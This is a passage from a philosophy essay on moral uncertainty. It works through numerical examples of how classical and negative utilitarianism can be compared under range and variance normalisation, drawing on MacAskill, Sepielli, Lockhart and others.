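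Jacob Ross's simpler version of the idea is to find two options whose difference in value we already know is the same on both theories, and use that difference as the unit. Mira could use the difference between having a headache and not having one, but only if she already knew that headaches were no worse than she used to think. Sepielli also considered a fixed standard, like the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram. Using an hour of pain as the standard would give Mira a shared unit of suffering, while using an hour of pleasure would give her a shared unit of happiness.

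Tarsney's version depends on why a theory gives things the weights it does. His example is Simone, who is torn between classical utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing. She might hold the second theory because she thinks deprivation is bad in itself, beyond the suffering it causes. In that case it gives more weight to the badly off than classical utilitarianism does, and the same weight to everyone else. Or she might think that people who already have enough cannot reasonably demand that others value the wellbeing of the well off as much as their own. Then it gives less weight to the well off than classical utilitarianism does.

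Weak negative utilitarians can have either kind of reason. Someone who thinks severe pain violates the person, as well as being unpleasant, has added something to the badness of suffering, which supports a shared happiness unit. Popper's remark that we are not called on to make a contented man happier is closer to Simone's second reason, and supports a shared suffering unit.

If Simone takes the double weight as a brute fact, Tarsney thinks she can still make a rough comparison. Her second theory plausibly gives the badly off at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and the well off at most as much. The interests of the badly off then count between 1 and 2 times as much as they do for a utilitarian. The same reasoning gives Mira a range from 1 (the shared suffering unit) to X (the shared happiness unit).

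How useful this is depends on X. If X is 2 and a life contains 1.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, the break-even credence is 67% on the shared suffering unit and 50% on the shared happiness unit, so Mira has a clear answer unless her credence is between 50% and 67%. If X is 100 and the life is like Jim's, she has no clear answer when her credence is between 9% and 91%.

MacAskill and colleagues also criticise a fuller version of Tarsney's account. On this version, people should assume that a good has the same value on every theory that includes it, unless they have some belief that explains a difference. Mira can't assume this about both happiness and suffering, because the two theories weigh them differently, so she needs a belief about which of them has changed in value. But sceptics deny that she must have any such belief, so the critics think the account relies on what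 it was supposed to establish.

### Amplified theories

In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a woman believes at first that the welfare of her family and friends is more valuable than that of strangers, but then comes to think that everyone's welfare is equally valuable. She might conclude that personal relationships add no value after all, so her family matters less than she thought. MacAskill and colleagues call this view Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she might conclude that she should treat everyone as kin, so strangers matter more than she thought, a view they call kinship utilitarianism. Both views rank all options in the same way, but more is at stake on kinship utilitarianism, which makes it an amplified version of the Benthamite view.

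They argue that the difference is real because the two views give different reasons. Both say that killing a stranger is wrong because it reduces welfare, but the kinship view adds that it violates a special relationship. Disappointment is fitting if her family has lost its special value, and perhaps wonder if she is now connected to everyone. The difference also affects what she should do. If she has 20% credence in kinship utilitarianism and 80% in a theory that isn't consequentialist, she should follow the utilitarian verdict more often than if the 20% were in the Benthamite view.

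By the same reasoning, weak negative utilitarianism could refer to two different theories. On the first, happiness matters much less than Mira thought, and she could reasonably feel that the good times in her life had lost some of their importance. On the second, suffering is much worse than she thought, and she could reasonably be horrified at how much of it she had ignored. Jim's life is worth −0.9 on the first theory and −90 on the second.

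MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people who don't know which amplification is right should divide their credence among several. The larger scale then dominates the average. If Mira divides her credence in weak negative utilitarianism evenly between the two versions, Jim's life is worth −45.45 on average, and the break-even credence is 9 / (9 + 45.45), or about 16.5%. That is much closer to the 9% under a shared happiness unit than to the 91% under a shared suffering unit.

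| Share of her negative utilitarian credence on the larger scale | Average value of Jim's life | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.9 | 90.9% |
| 1% | −1.79 | 83.4% |
| 10% | −9.81 | 47.8% |
| 50% | −45.45 | 16.5% |
| 100% | −90 | 9.1% |

To get a break-even credence of 50%, she would have to put only one eleventh of her negative utilitarian credence on the larger scale.

The two-envelopes problem also returns, because these figures fix the classical value of Jim's life at 9 and let the negative utilitarian value vary. Suppose instead that a lifelong weak negative utilitarian starts to take the classical view seriously. He fixes his own value for Jim's life at −0.9 and is unsure whether the classical value is 9 (if the theories share a unit of suffering) or 0.09 (if they share a unit of happiness). With an even split, the average classical value is 4.545, and the break-even credence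 is 83.5%. If he and Mira both have a credence of 0.5 in negative utilitarianism, he should create the life and she should not, even though both split their credence evenly between the same two units.

Larger amplifications cause a further problem because they can dominate the average even when they are unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues think we should obviously be much more confident in a prioritarianism that values a year of healthy life about as much as utilitarianism does than in one that values it a million times as much. But the second version will still contribute more to the average unless it is at least a million times less likely than the first. Suppose Mira considers versions of weak negative utilitarianism that are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on times as strong, and gives them a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on of her credence in the theory. Each version adds the same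 amount to the expected stakes, so the total is infinite. If the classical stakes are finite, any credence in negative utilitarianism would then settle the choice.

### Where a difference in amplification could come from

Sophie's two theories have different reasons behind them, but most amplifications of a theory have the same reasons behind them as the original. If one multiplies weak negative utilitarianism by 37, it is hard to see what would make the result a different theory rather than the same theory with bigger numbers. If nothing does, then dividing one's credence among amplifications only hides an arbitrary choice of scale.

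MacAskill and colleagues reply that there is a universal scale of choiceworthiness, which they compare to mass. Some philosophers think facts about mass are fundamentally facts about which objects are heavier than others and by what ratio. On this view, a world in which everything had twice the mass would be no different from ours. Others think each object has its own amount of mass, so the doubled world would be different. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view about choiceworthiness. Each option has some amount of it, and two theories can disagree about the amount even if they agree about every ratio. If they are right, there is an answer to whether suffering is worse on Mira's new theory than on her old one.

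This explains what a difference in amplification would be, but Mira still has to work out which amplification to believe. MacAskill and colleagues think she should do this much as she would assess any moral theory, using arguments and her intuitions about particular cases. They also recommend changing one's beliefs no more than the new arguments require. If an argument has convinced Mira that happiness is worthless, she should leave her view of suffering alone, so that the old and new theories share a unit of suffering. For the weak theory, she could lower her value for happiness and keep her value for suffering, or do the reverse. Both changes are small, so the choice depends on what persuaded her. If a thought experiment made pleasures seem trivial, she should lower the value of happiness, and if she read survivors' accounts of torture, she should raise the badness of suffering.

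A drawback of the universal scale is that it requires amounts of choiceworthiness to exist independently of how options compare. On the rival view, only the comparisons are real. MacAskill and colleagues concede that people who give this view some credence may find that theories which depend on it can't be compared with the others.

Stefan Riedener tries to do without such amounts. He objects to treating comparisons between theories as facts about value that hold independently of anyone's deliberation. If strict negative utilitarianism is true, for example, happiness has no value, and it is puzzling what could make it true that suffering would be exactly as bad if happiness did have value. On his *constructivist* account, a comparison is correct if an ideal deliberator would reach it by applying good norms of reasoning to the question of what to do under uncertainty. These norms could include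 changing one's beliefs as little as possible.

Ross's other proposal also starts from decisions, inferring the comparison between theories from what a person should do at a given credence. MacAskill and colleagues think this reverses the order of explanation. In their example, Kate has 20% credence in Singer's view about giving to the poor. It seems right for her to donate, but only because it is already clear that much more is at stake if Singer is right. Constructivism has an answer to this objection, since the norms of reasoning are supposed to explain why she should donate.

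If the norms favour small changes of belief, constructivism leads to the same advice for Mira as MacAskill and colleagues give, but it doesn't assume a universal scale. She should use a shared suffering unit if she has simply stopped valuing happiness, and for the weak theory she should consider what persuaded her. But if her reasons favour neither unit, the norms may not favour one either, and an ideal deliberator would then have no basis for choosing.

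### Leaving the scale imprecise

Mira could also accept that the comparison has no exact answer. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Carr, 2022) is mainly about theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. Carr represents choiceworthiness in such theories by a set of numbers instead of a single one. The same method works for two precise theories that can only be compared imprecisely. Mira would calculate the expected value of each option on every scale she considers acceptable, then apply a rule for choosing when the scales favor different options. At a credence of 0.5, creating Jim's life is worth 4.05 on the shared suffering unit and −40.5 on the shared happiness unit, while not creating it is worth 0 on both.

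A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one acceptable scale. Mira may then create the life or not, as she may at any credence between 1/11 and 10/11. Carr notes that such rules can allow a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative. Mira might pay a small sum to arrange for the life to exist, which is best on one scale, and later pay again to cancel it, which is best on the other. The life would then not exist and she would have less money for painkillers, which is worse on both theories than having done nothing. A stricter rule, Caprice, prevents this by allowing a series of choices only if every choice in it is best on the same scale.

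More cautious rules go by the worst case. Under one of them, Mira should choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, so she should not create the life, because 0 is better than −40.5. Under its optimistic counterpart, she should choose the option whose highest expected value is highest, so she should create it. A Hurwicz rule is a compromise that gives the worst case a weight between 0 and 1 and the best case the rest. Under this rule, she should create the life only if the weight on the worst case is below 1/11.

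But that threshold depends on which theory's numbers Mira holds fixed. If she keeps the negative utilitarian value at −0.9 and lets the classical value be either 9 or 0.09, the combined values are 4.05 and −0.405, and the threshold rises to 10/11. The permissive rule gives the same answer either way, because it depends only on which option is best on each scale.

Carr prefers an approach that doesn't compare theories. On this approach, Mira would assign credences directly to claims about how choiceworthy creating the life is, such as that it is good, slightly bad or terrible, and would stipulate how far apart these are. She wouldn't need to convert one theory's units into another's, but she would still have to decide how likely "slightly bad" is compared with "terrible". For Jim's life, that means dividing her credence between −0.9 and −90.

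## Four possible futures under range normalisation

Someone who finds no unit shared by classical and negative utilitarianism can still put them on one scale by applying a rule. The simplest rule uses only the best and worst options on each theory and makes the distance between them the same for every theory. Ted Lockhart proposed it in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Later writers call it range normalisation.

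Lockhart applied the principle to one decision at a time. In the wording that MacAskill and colleagues quote, the maximum degrees of rightness that competing theories assign to the possible actions in a situation "should be considered equal", and so should the minimum degrees. He made an exception for a theory on which all the actions are equally right. It has no range to stretch, so he counted every action as maximally right on it, and it therefore has no effect on the choice. One can then apply MEC as usual. The procedure resembles range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. Here the voters are the theories, weighted by credence, and each has to use the whole scale.

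### Scoring the futures

Suppose a planner can bring about one of four futures, with made-up amounts of happiness and suffering. In the first, nobody exists. In the second, a small, careful population lives well and suffers very little. The third has twenty times as much happiness as the second but a hundred times as much suffering. The fourth is a dystopia with no happiness.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Classical value | Strict negative value | Classical, scaled | Strict negative, scaled |
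|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.526 | 1 |
| Small | 50 | 1 | 49 | −1 | 0.552 | 0.999 |
| Large | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dystopia | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Range normalisation subtracts a theory's lowest value from each of its values, then divides by the theory's range. The classical values run from −1,000 to 900, a range of 1,900, so the small future gets (49 + 1,000) / 1,900 = 0.552. The strict negative values run from −1,000 to 0, so the same future gets (−1 + 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.999.

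After scaling, the large future scores 0.448 higher than the small one under classical utilitarianism and 0.099 lower under strict negative utilitarianism. The break-even credence in strict negative utilitarianism is therefore 0.448 / (0.448 + 0.099), or about 82%. The small future scores 0.0258 higher than no future under the classical theory and 0.001 lower under the negative one, so the break-even credence between those two is about 96%. The planner should choose the large future if her credence in strict negative utilitarianism is below 82%, the small one if it is between 82% and 96%, and no future if it is above 96%.

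Now suppose the dystopia turns out to be impossible. Both thresholds fall, even though both theories ranked it last, because the classical values now run from 0 to 900 and the strict negative ones from −100 to 0.

| Scale | Large gives way to small | Small gives way to none | Weight of suffering on the strict theory, relative to the classical one (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation, all four futures | 82% | 96% | 1.9 |
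| Range normalisation, no dystopia | 49% | 84% | 9 |
| Shared suffering unit, with or without the dystopia | 90% | 98% | 1 |

A planner with 60% credence in strict negative utilitarianism should choose the large future when the dystopia is on the list and the small one when it is not. At 90%, she should choose the small future when the dystopia is on the list and no future when it is not.

### How a horror on the list changes the scale

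No option can contain less than zero suffering, so strict negative utilitarianism cannot value any option above zero. Whenever one option contains no suffering, the theory's range is the amount of suffering in the worst option. Adding the dystopia multiplies that range by ten, from 100 to 1,000. The classical range slightly more than doubles, from 900 to 1,900, because it already included a large amount of happiness. The difference between 1 and 100 units of suffering shrinks as a share of the negative utilitarian scale from 99% to 9.9%.

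Negative utilitarianism loses influence over the other three futures, even though the added future is one its supporters consider terrible. A worse dystopia reduces that influence further, but only up to a limit. For a dystopia with D units of suffering, where D is at least 100, k = 1 + 900/D. With D at 10,000, k is 1.09 and the thresholds are about 89% and 98%. As D grows, the dystopia accounts for nearly all of both ranges, so making the ranges equal has almost the same effect as using a shared unit of suffering.

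Lockhart's principle makes the scale depend on which options are listed, so anyone who can add options can exploit it. An adviser who wants the large future, and who knows that the planner's credence is 60%, need only point out that a dystopia is also possible. People can almost always do something dreadful that they would never consider. If "all possible actions" includes those, strict negative utilitarianism will usually have little more influence than it has with a shared suffering unit, but it may have several times as much if the list contains only the serious proposals.

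### Sepielli's objections

One of Andrew Sepielli's 2013 objections to the principle, as MacAskill and colleagues report it, is that it cannot account for a decision having higher stakes on one theory than on another. The problem is clearest when there are only two options and the theories disagree about them. Each theory then gives 1 to the option it favours and 0 to the other, so the break-even credence is always 50%. Under the principle, the foundation choosing between the music festival and the pain clinic should follow the theory it finds more likely, and so should someone who could create 1,000 units of happiness by causing a single pinprick. Strict negative utilitarianism would be indifferent without the pinprick and so have no influence, but adding the pinprick gives it as much influence as a massacre would.

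With two options, then, range normalisation gives the same advice as following one's favourite theory, which MEC was meant to improve on.

Sepielli also objected that the principle compares the same two theories differently in different decisions. For example, the break-even credence for choosing between the small future and no future is 50% when these are the only options, 84% when the large future is added and 96% when the dystopia is added too. A unit of suffering counts 49 times as much on the negative theory as on the classical one in the first case, 9 times as much in the second and 1.9 times as much in the third.

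As Tarsney summarises the objection, such inconsistency can require a person to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she takes seriously. Suppose the planner, her credence still at 60%, has to settle two planets. For the first, she chooses the large future from the four in the table. For the second, no dystopia is possible, and the large future would contain only 90 units of suffering instead of 100. The break-even credence between large and small is again about 49%, so she chooses the small future. Together, the two planets have 1,050 units of happiness and 101 of suffering. Putting the small population on the first planet and the large one on the second would have produced the same happiness with only 91 units of suffering, which is better on both theories.

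MacAskill and colleagues, whose preferred rule also works within a single decision, think the objections about stakes and inconsistency lose their force if the theories are truly incomparable, because there is then no fact about which theory has more at stake. The rule is only a way of reaching a decision, so its results in different cases cannot contradict each other as claims about how the theories compare. This is a fair answer to the complaint about shifting values of k. It is a weaker answer to the case of the planner with two planets, because each theory, taken alone, ranks her plan below the alternative, and so we can see that the plan is bad without comparing the theories.

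Using one fixed list for every decision would avoid the inconsistency, and the obvious candidate is the list of all conceivable options. Sepielli proposed this version without endorsing it, and pointed out that it fails for theories that have no best or no worst conceivable option. Tarsney notes that this is true of most forms of consequentialism. Strict negative utilitarianism has a best option, a world without suffering, but no worst one, since there could always be another victim. Classical utilitarianism has neither a best option nor a worst one.

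One could try to avoid this by imposing limits on happiness and suffering. Let the best conceivable future have H units of happiness and no suffering, and the worst have D units of suffering and no happiness. The classical range is H + D and the strict negative range is D, so k = 1 + H/D. This makes k equal to 2 if the limits are equal, and 11 if the limit on happiness is ten times the limit on suffering. Without limits, H/D is undefined, so the rule does not determine k.

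Sepielli's most basic complaint was that the principle is arbitrary. He asked why one should equalise the distance from the worst option to the best rather than, say, from the average option to the best. The economist Amartya Sen had raised the same problem for comparing different people's preferences. He wrote that setting everyone's worst alternative to 0 and their best to 1 may look fair, but one could just as well set the worst to 0 and make the values of all the alternatives add up to 1. When every person or theory ranks the same number of options, this second method equalises the distance from the worst to the average.

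For the four futures, all three rules sound even-handed, but they disagree.

| Distance made equal | k | Large gives way to small | Small gives way to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (Lockhart) | 1.9 | 82% | 96% |
| Average to best (Sepielli's example) | 3.3 | 72% | 94% |
| Worst to average (Sen's example) | 1.4 | 86% | 97% |

A planner with 75% credence in strict negative utilitarianism should choose the large future under Lockhart's rule and the small one under the rule in Sepielli's example. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli attributes most of the difficulties to Lockhart's imposing the scale from outside the theories. A person's choice of method then partly determines what she ought to do, though that choice seems irrelevant.

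### Fairness between theories

Lockhart anticipated the objection that his principle was ad hoc. He defended it as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories", comparable to the democratic practice of counting every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly each voter feels. On this view, leaving the stakes out of the principle is not a defect.

Sepielli replies that one cannot treat a theory fairly or unfairly. Unlike voters, who have a claim to equal treatment, strict negative utilitarianism has no interests to neglect. MacAskill and colleagues agree that we cannot use fairness to work out how theories really compare. If one theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, they think we should represent it that way. But where there is no fact about how the theories compare, they find it reasonable to want a method that isn't biased towards any of them, so that theories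 with equal credence have "equal say". They point out that Lockhart never argued that equal ranges give equal say, which he would still need to show.

One argument for range normalisation starts from a suggestion in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020). The paper suggests measuring a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference, since a theory that gave every option the same value would never affect a choice. The result depends on how one measures distance. One measure is the largest gap, across all options, between the theory's values and those of the closest indifferent theory. For strict negative utilitarianism in the table, the closest indifferent theory gives every future −500, and the largest gap is 500. For classical utilitarianism, it gives every future −50, and the largest gap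 is 950. In each case the distance is half the range, so on this measure equal ranges give equal influence.

This makes the rule less arbitrary, but the measure ignores everything between the two extremes. A theory that valued the four futures at 0, −999, −999 and −1,000 would be as far from indifference as strict negative utilitarianism, but it would have far more influence over the choice between no future and the small one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find it more natural to use a measure that takes every option into account, which leads to variance normalisation.

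### Theories with only two values

Their main example against range normalisation involves a theory of this lopsided kind. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is as good as ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying.

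If the rule equalises the ranges over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord add that this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%, which they find incredible. Suppose her family has four members, each worth one unit on a utilitarian scale that runs from minus ten billion to plus ten billion. Saving them takes up 4 parts in 20 billion of that scale, while the lie takes up the whole absolutist scale. She could lie only if her credence in absolutism were below about one in five billion.

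The absolutist theory gets this power because it sorts almost everything into two classes, permissible and forbidden, with little or no difference within each class. Any choice between the classes uses its full range. The utilitarian theory spreads its range over an enormous variety of outcomes, so an ordinary choice uses almost none of it. (Lockhart's own version, which looks at one decision at a time, would let Sophie lie. She has only two options, and utilitarianism is the more likely theory.)

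A negative utilitarian could also hold a two-valued theory, caring only about whether a future contains extreme suffering, such as torture. Suppose the large future and the dystopia contain some, while the suffering in the small future is mild. The theory then gives 1 to no future and to the small future, and 0 to the other two. With all four futures on the list, the small future replaces the large one as the best option at a credence of about 31% in this theory, compared with 82% for strict negative utilitarianism. The small future remains best at every higher credence short of certainty, because the two-valued theory values it and no future equally.

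Making the dystopia worse now has the opposite effect.

| Suffering in the dystopia | Break-even credence between large and small, strict theory | Break-even credence between large and small, two-valued theory |
|---|---|---|
| No dystopia on the list | 49% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.085% |

A worse dystopia stretches the classical scale, so the 851 units between the large future and the small one take up a smaller share of it. The two-valued scale does not stretch, because on that theory the dystopia is no worse than the large future. With a bad enough dystopia on the list, any credence above zero in the two-valued theory is enough to rule out the large future. The theory therefore behaves like Sophie's absolutism, even under Lockhart's version, as long as one available option is terrible enough.

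Few people who worry about extreme suffering would accept this theory as it stands, because it counts one victim and a billion as equally bad. But a small adjustment for the number of victims barely changes the result. If the large future scores 0.1 and the dystopia 0, the break-even credence in the four-future case rises only from 31% to 33%. If badness is fully proportional to the number of victims, the theory again has a long tail of values below zero, and adding a worse dystopia weakens it just as it weakens strict negative utilitarianism. Under range normalisation, people who think a billion victims are a billion times as bad as one therefore have less influence over the choice between the large and small futures than people who think the number hardly matters.

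## The same four futures under variance normalisation

Variance normalisation uses every option to set the scale, not only the best and the worst. Variance measures the spread of a set of numbers as their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To give every theory the same variance, we subtract a theory's mean value from its value for each option, then divide by the standard deviation of the theory's values.

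Strict negative utilitarianism values the planner's four futures at 0, −1, −100 and −1,000, so its mean is −275.25. The squared distances from that mean average about 176,738, which makes the standard deviation 420.4. The large future therefore scores (−100 + 275.25) / 420.4 = 0.417. The classical values have a mean of −12.75 and a standard deviation of 673.

| Future | Classical value | Strict negative value | Classical, scaled | Strict negative, scaled |
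|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.655 |
| Small | 49 | −1 | 0.092 | 0.652 |
| Large | 900 | −100 | 1.356 | 0.417 |
| Dystopia | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1.467 | −1.724 |

The large future scores 1.264 higher than the small one on the classical theory and 0.235 lower on the strict theory, so the break-even credence in the strict theory is 1.264 / (1.264 + 0.235), or 84%.

| Futures on the list | Rule | Large gives way to small | Small gives way to none | k |
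|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Range | 82% | 96% | 1.9 |
| All four | Variance | 84% | 97% | 1.6 |
| No dystopia | Range | 49% | 84% | 9 |
| No dystopia | Variance | 49% | 85% | 8.8 |

With so few options, the two rules nearly agree. Under both, the dystopia reduces the influence of strict negative utilitarianism, and k approaches 1 as the dystopia gets worse.

In general, k is the standard deviation of h − s divided by the standard deviation of s. If happiness and suffering vary equally across the options and are uncorrelated, k is √2, or about 1.4. If the futures differ only in size, and each has ten times as much happiness as suffering, the classical value is always 9s and k is 9. The two theories then cancel exactly when they are equally likely, so the planner should follow the one she finds more likely.

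### Two arguments about equal say

The case for variance normalisation is that it gives theories "equal say", meaning equal influence at equal credence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* offers two arguments for this claim. The first measures a theory's influence by its ordinary straight-line distance from complete indifference. Measuring that distance by the largest single gap instead leads to range normalisation.

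With two options, A and B, each theory can be plotted as a point, with its value for A on the horizontal axis and its value for B on the vertical axis. Theories that are indifferent between A and B lie on the diagonal. A theory that values A at −4 and B at 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one that values them at 3 and 4, so its values must be divided by five for the two theories to have equal influence. With more options, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean of the original theory's values. The distance to it is the standard deviation times a constant, so theories are equally far from indifference only if their variances are equal.

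A third way to measure distance is to add up the absolute gaps. This leads to a rule that equalises the average distance from the median, which gives a k of about 1.8 for the four futures. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice, although it is the only one in its family that treats all directions alike. They conclude that the argument reduces the number of plausible rules but does not settle which one is right.

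The second argument comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the election if all the ways others could vote are equally likely. The counterpart for a theory is the effect of a tiny rise in its credence when we know nothing about how the rest of the credence is distributed. Consider two options whose values differ by d under the theory. The extra credence changes the gap between their combined scores by an amount proportional to d, so it reverses their order only if the gap was already smaller than that. For small shifts, the chance of this is also proportional to d. When the order reverses, the outcome improves by d according to the theory. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance.

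If only the chance of changing the decision mattered, the right rule would equalise the average of d, which is the mean absolute difference between options. That rule gives a k of 1.9 for the four futures. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think the size of the improvement should count too, because for a utilitarian, getting the decision right matters far more when a million lives are at stake than when the issue is a pinprick.

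This argument assumes ignorance about the rival theories, but the planner knows that the strict theory's rival here is classical utilitarianism, which also ranks the dystopia worst. Pairs that include the dystopia account for 99% of the strict theory's squared differences. Nearly all of its "say" therefore goes to comparisons on which the two theories agree, leaving little for the choice among the other three futures. One can reply that equal say is meant to hold across all the rivals a theory might face. That ideal is coherent, but it does not guarantee equal influence for someone torn between these two theories.

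### Theories with most options near the ceiling

MacAskill and colleagues call a theory "top-heavy" if most options lie near its maximum value and a few lie far below. Strict negative utilitarianism gives every option without suffering its maximum value of zero, and it has no minimum. Whether most options lie near the maximum depends on the list of options. On the planner's list, three futures lie within 100 units of zero and the fourth lies 1,000 units below it.

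Because of this shape, the theory's mean of −275.25 is much closer to its best value than to its worst. The maximum–mean rule, which equalises the distance from the mean to the best value, divides the theory's values by 275.25. The mean–minimum rule, which equalises the distance from the worst value to the mean, divides them by 724.75.

This is a bias because it favours the theory over its mirror image, which values the four futures at 0, 1, 100 and 1,000. Nobody believes the mirror theory, which prefers the dystopia, but it has the same differences in value with the signs reversed, so the two should cancel out at equal credence. They do under variance normalisation, because both have a standard deviation of 420.4, and under range normalisation. But the maximum–mean rule gives the strict theory's differences in value 2.6 times the weight of the mirror theory's, so someone evenly divided between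 the two would always follow the strict theory. The mean–minimum rule has the opposite bias.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord see no reason to treat rare, extremely bad outcomes differently from rare, extremely good ones when setting a scale. Negative utilitarians do see a difference in value between them, but the theory's numbers already include that difference, so using it again to choose the scale would count it twice.

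*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on joint work with the same three philosophers, still defends the maximum–mean rule. It treats the mean as the result of a random choice and the maximum as the result of the best choice. On this view, a decision-maker's whole job is, in a sense, to get from the mean to the maximum, so it is unclear why the worst option should matter. The essay acknowledges that the rule fails the mirror-image test.

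### A cap on fanaticism

On a shared happiness unit, the influence of weak negative utilitarianism can grow without limit as X, the extra weight it gives to suffering, increases. Variance normalisation prevents this. Dividing h − Xs by X gives h/X − s, which ranks every option and gamble as h − Xs does. As X grows, h/X shrinks towards zero, so the normalised values approach those of the strict theory.

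The effect is easy to see in the choice between the large future and the small one, with all four futures on the list.

| X | Break-even credence, shared happiness unit | Break-even credence, variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7% | 85.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.086% | 84.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00086% | 84.3% |

Range normalisation has the same kind of cap, since it also ignores the units in which someone wrote the theory down.

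Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want such a cap because of cases like this one. A person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has the rest of her credence in a view on which lying is wrong unless it brings a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views agree on the value of saving a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. They call this conclusion perverse.

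Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, agrees that normalisation avoids fanaticism but finds it unacceptable because it makes MEC insensitive to stakes. The table partly supports this complaint. Someone who comes to think that suffering counts a million times as much as happiness, rather than a hundred times, has changed her moral view enormously, yet the break-even credence moves by about one percentage point. The rule has discarded something important if the larger X means that suffering is really that much worse, but very little if it means only that happiness matters less.

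Putting bounds on every theory's values would also avoid fanaticism. Baker replies that this is not an option for anyone with some credence in a theory whose values are unbounded. On a total view of welfare, for example, we can always make the world better by adding another happy person.

### Weighting the options

So far, each of the four futures has counted once. Suppose the dystopia could have either a red flag or a blue one. If we count these as separate futures, the total rises to five and k falls from 1.6 to 1.5. The flag's colour doesn't affect the value either theory assigns to the dystopia, but counting both versions changes the exchange rate between the theories. Range normalisation avoids this problem because a duplicate never changes the best or worst value.

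MacAskill and colleagues respond by adding a *measure*, which gives each possible option a weight so that the weights sum to 1. Each option counts towards the mean and variance in proportion to its weight. If the dystopia has a weight of 1/4, its two versions might have 1/8 each, and the variance stays the same however one divides the 1/4 between them.

The measure solves the problem of duplicates, but someone has to choose it, and that choice affects the results. In the next table, the dystopia has the weight shown and the other three futures share the rest equally.

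| Weight of the dystopia | k | Large gives way to small | Small gives way to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 84% | 97% |
| 1% | 4.0 | 68% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 7.4 | 54% | 87% |
| 0 | 8.8 | 49% | 85% |

Under range normalisation, k is 1.9 whenever the dystopia is on the list and jumps to 9 when it is removed. Under variance normalisation, k changes gradually with the dystopia's weight, which seems better, since a barely relevant possibility should not have the same effect as a central one. But the planner now needs to know how much weight the dystopia should get, and she can't work that out from either moral theory.

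*Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises a related problem about irrelevant information. Suppose the planner will receive one of two proposals, with equal probability, and decides in advance how to answer each. The first is a concert that would add 2 units of happiness, and strict negative utilitarians are indifferent to it. The second would add 2 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and classical utilitarians are indifferent to it. She can accept or reject each, which gives her four possible policies. If the policies have equal weight, their expected values have a standard deviation of 0.5 on both theories, so k is 1.

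Suppose the second proposal is equally likely to arrive in red or blue ink. If she also counts policies that accept it in one colour and reject it in the other, the standard deviation on the strict theory falls to about 0.35, and k rises to 1.4. Counting these policies increases the influence of negative utilitarianism by 41%, although the colour is irrelevant on both theories. The range on each theory is still 1. A measure could prevent this by giving no weight to policies that depend on the colour, but one would first have to identify every such irrelevant detail. The essay treats this as a big worry, and the simple range rule has the best formal properties of the five rules compared.

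### Rare horrors

Variance normalisation was partly a response to two-valued theories such as absolutism about lying. Under range normalisation, a credence of only about one in five billion in absolutism was enough to forbid Sophie's lie to the murderer. Suppose instead that we equalise the theories' variances, that half of all possible options involve lying, and that the utilitarian values have a standard deviation of 100 lives. Lying is then 2 standard deviations worse than not lying on the absolutist theory, and saving a family of four is worth 0.04 standard deviations on the utilitarian one, so Sophie may lie if her credence in absolutism is below about 2%.

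This result depends on lies being common among the options. Suppose a theory cares only about whether an option causes extreme suffering, and assigns −1 to options that do and 0 to the rest. If the options that do have measure q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Dividing by it puts the two groups 1/√(q(1 − q)) apart, which is about 1/√q when q is small.

| Measure of options causing extreme suffering, q | Gap in standard deviations | Credence needed to outweigh a one-standard-deviation gain |
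|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 1/100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

So when q is one in a million, a credence of about 0.1% in this theory can outweigh a gain of one standard deviation on classical utilitarianism. The required credence approaches zero as q does. The cap applies to a theory's average influence across all options, weighted by their measure, so a theory that assigns almost all options the same value can have its influence concentrated on the few choices where the values differ.

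One can defend this as a reasonable division of influence, because a person who follows the rule would ignore the theory in almost every decision and take it very seriously when extreme suffering is at stake. But the rarity of an act has no obvious bearing on how bad it is. If new technology made it easy to cause extreme suffering, and the measure reflected this, the rule would give each case less weight.

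### Available or conceivable options

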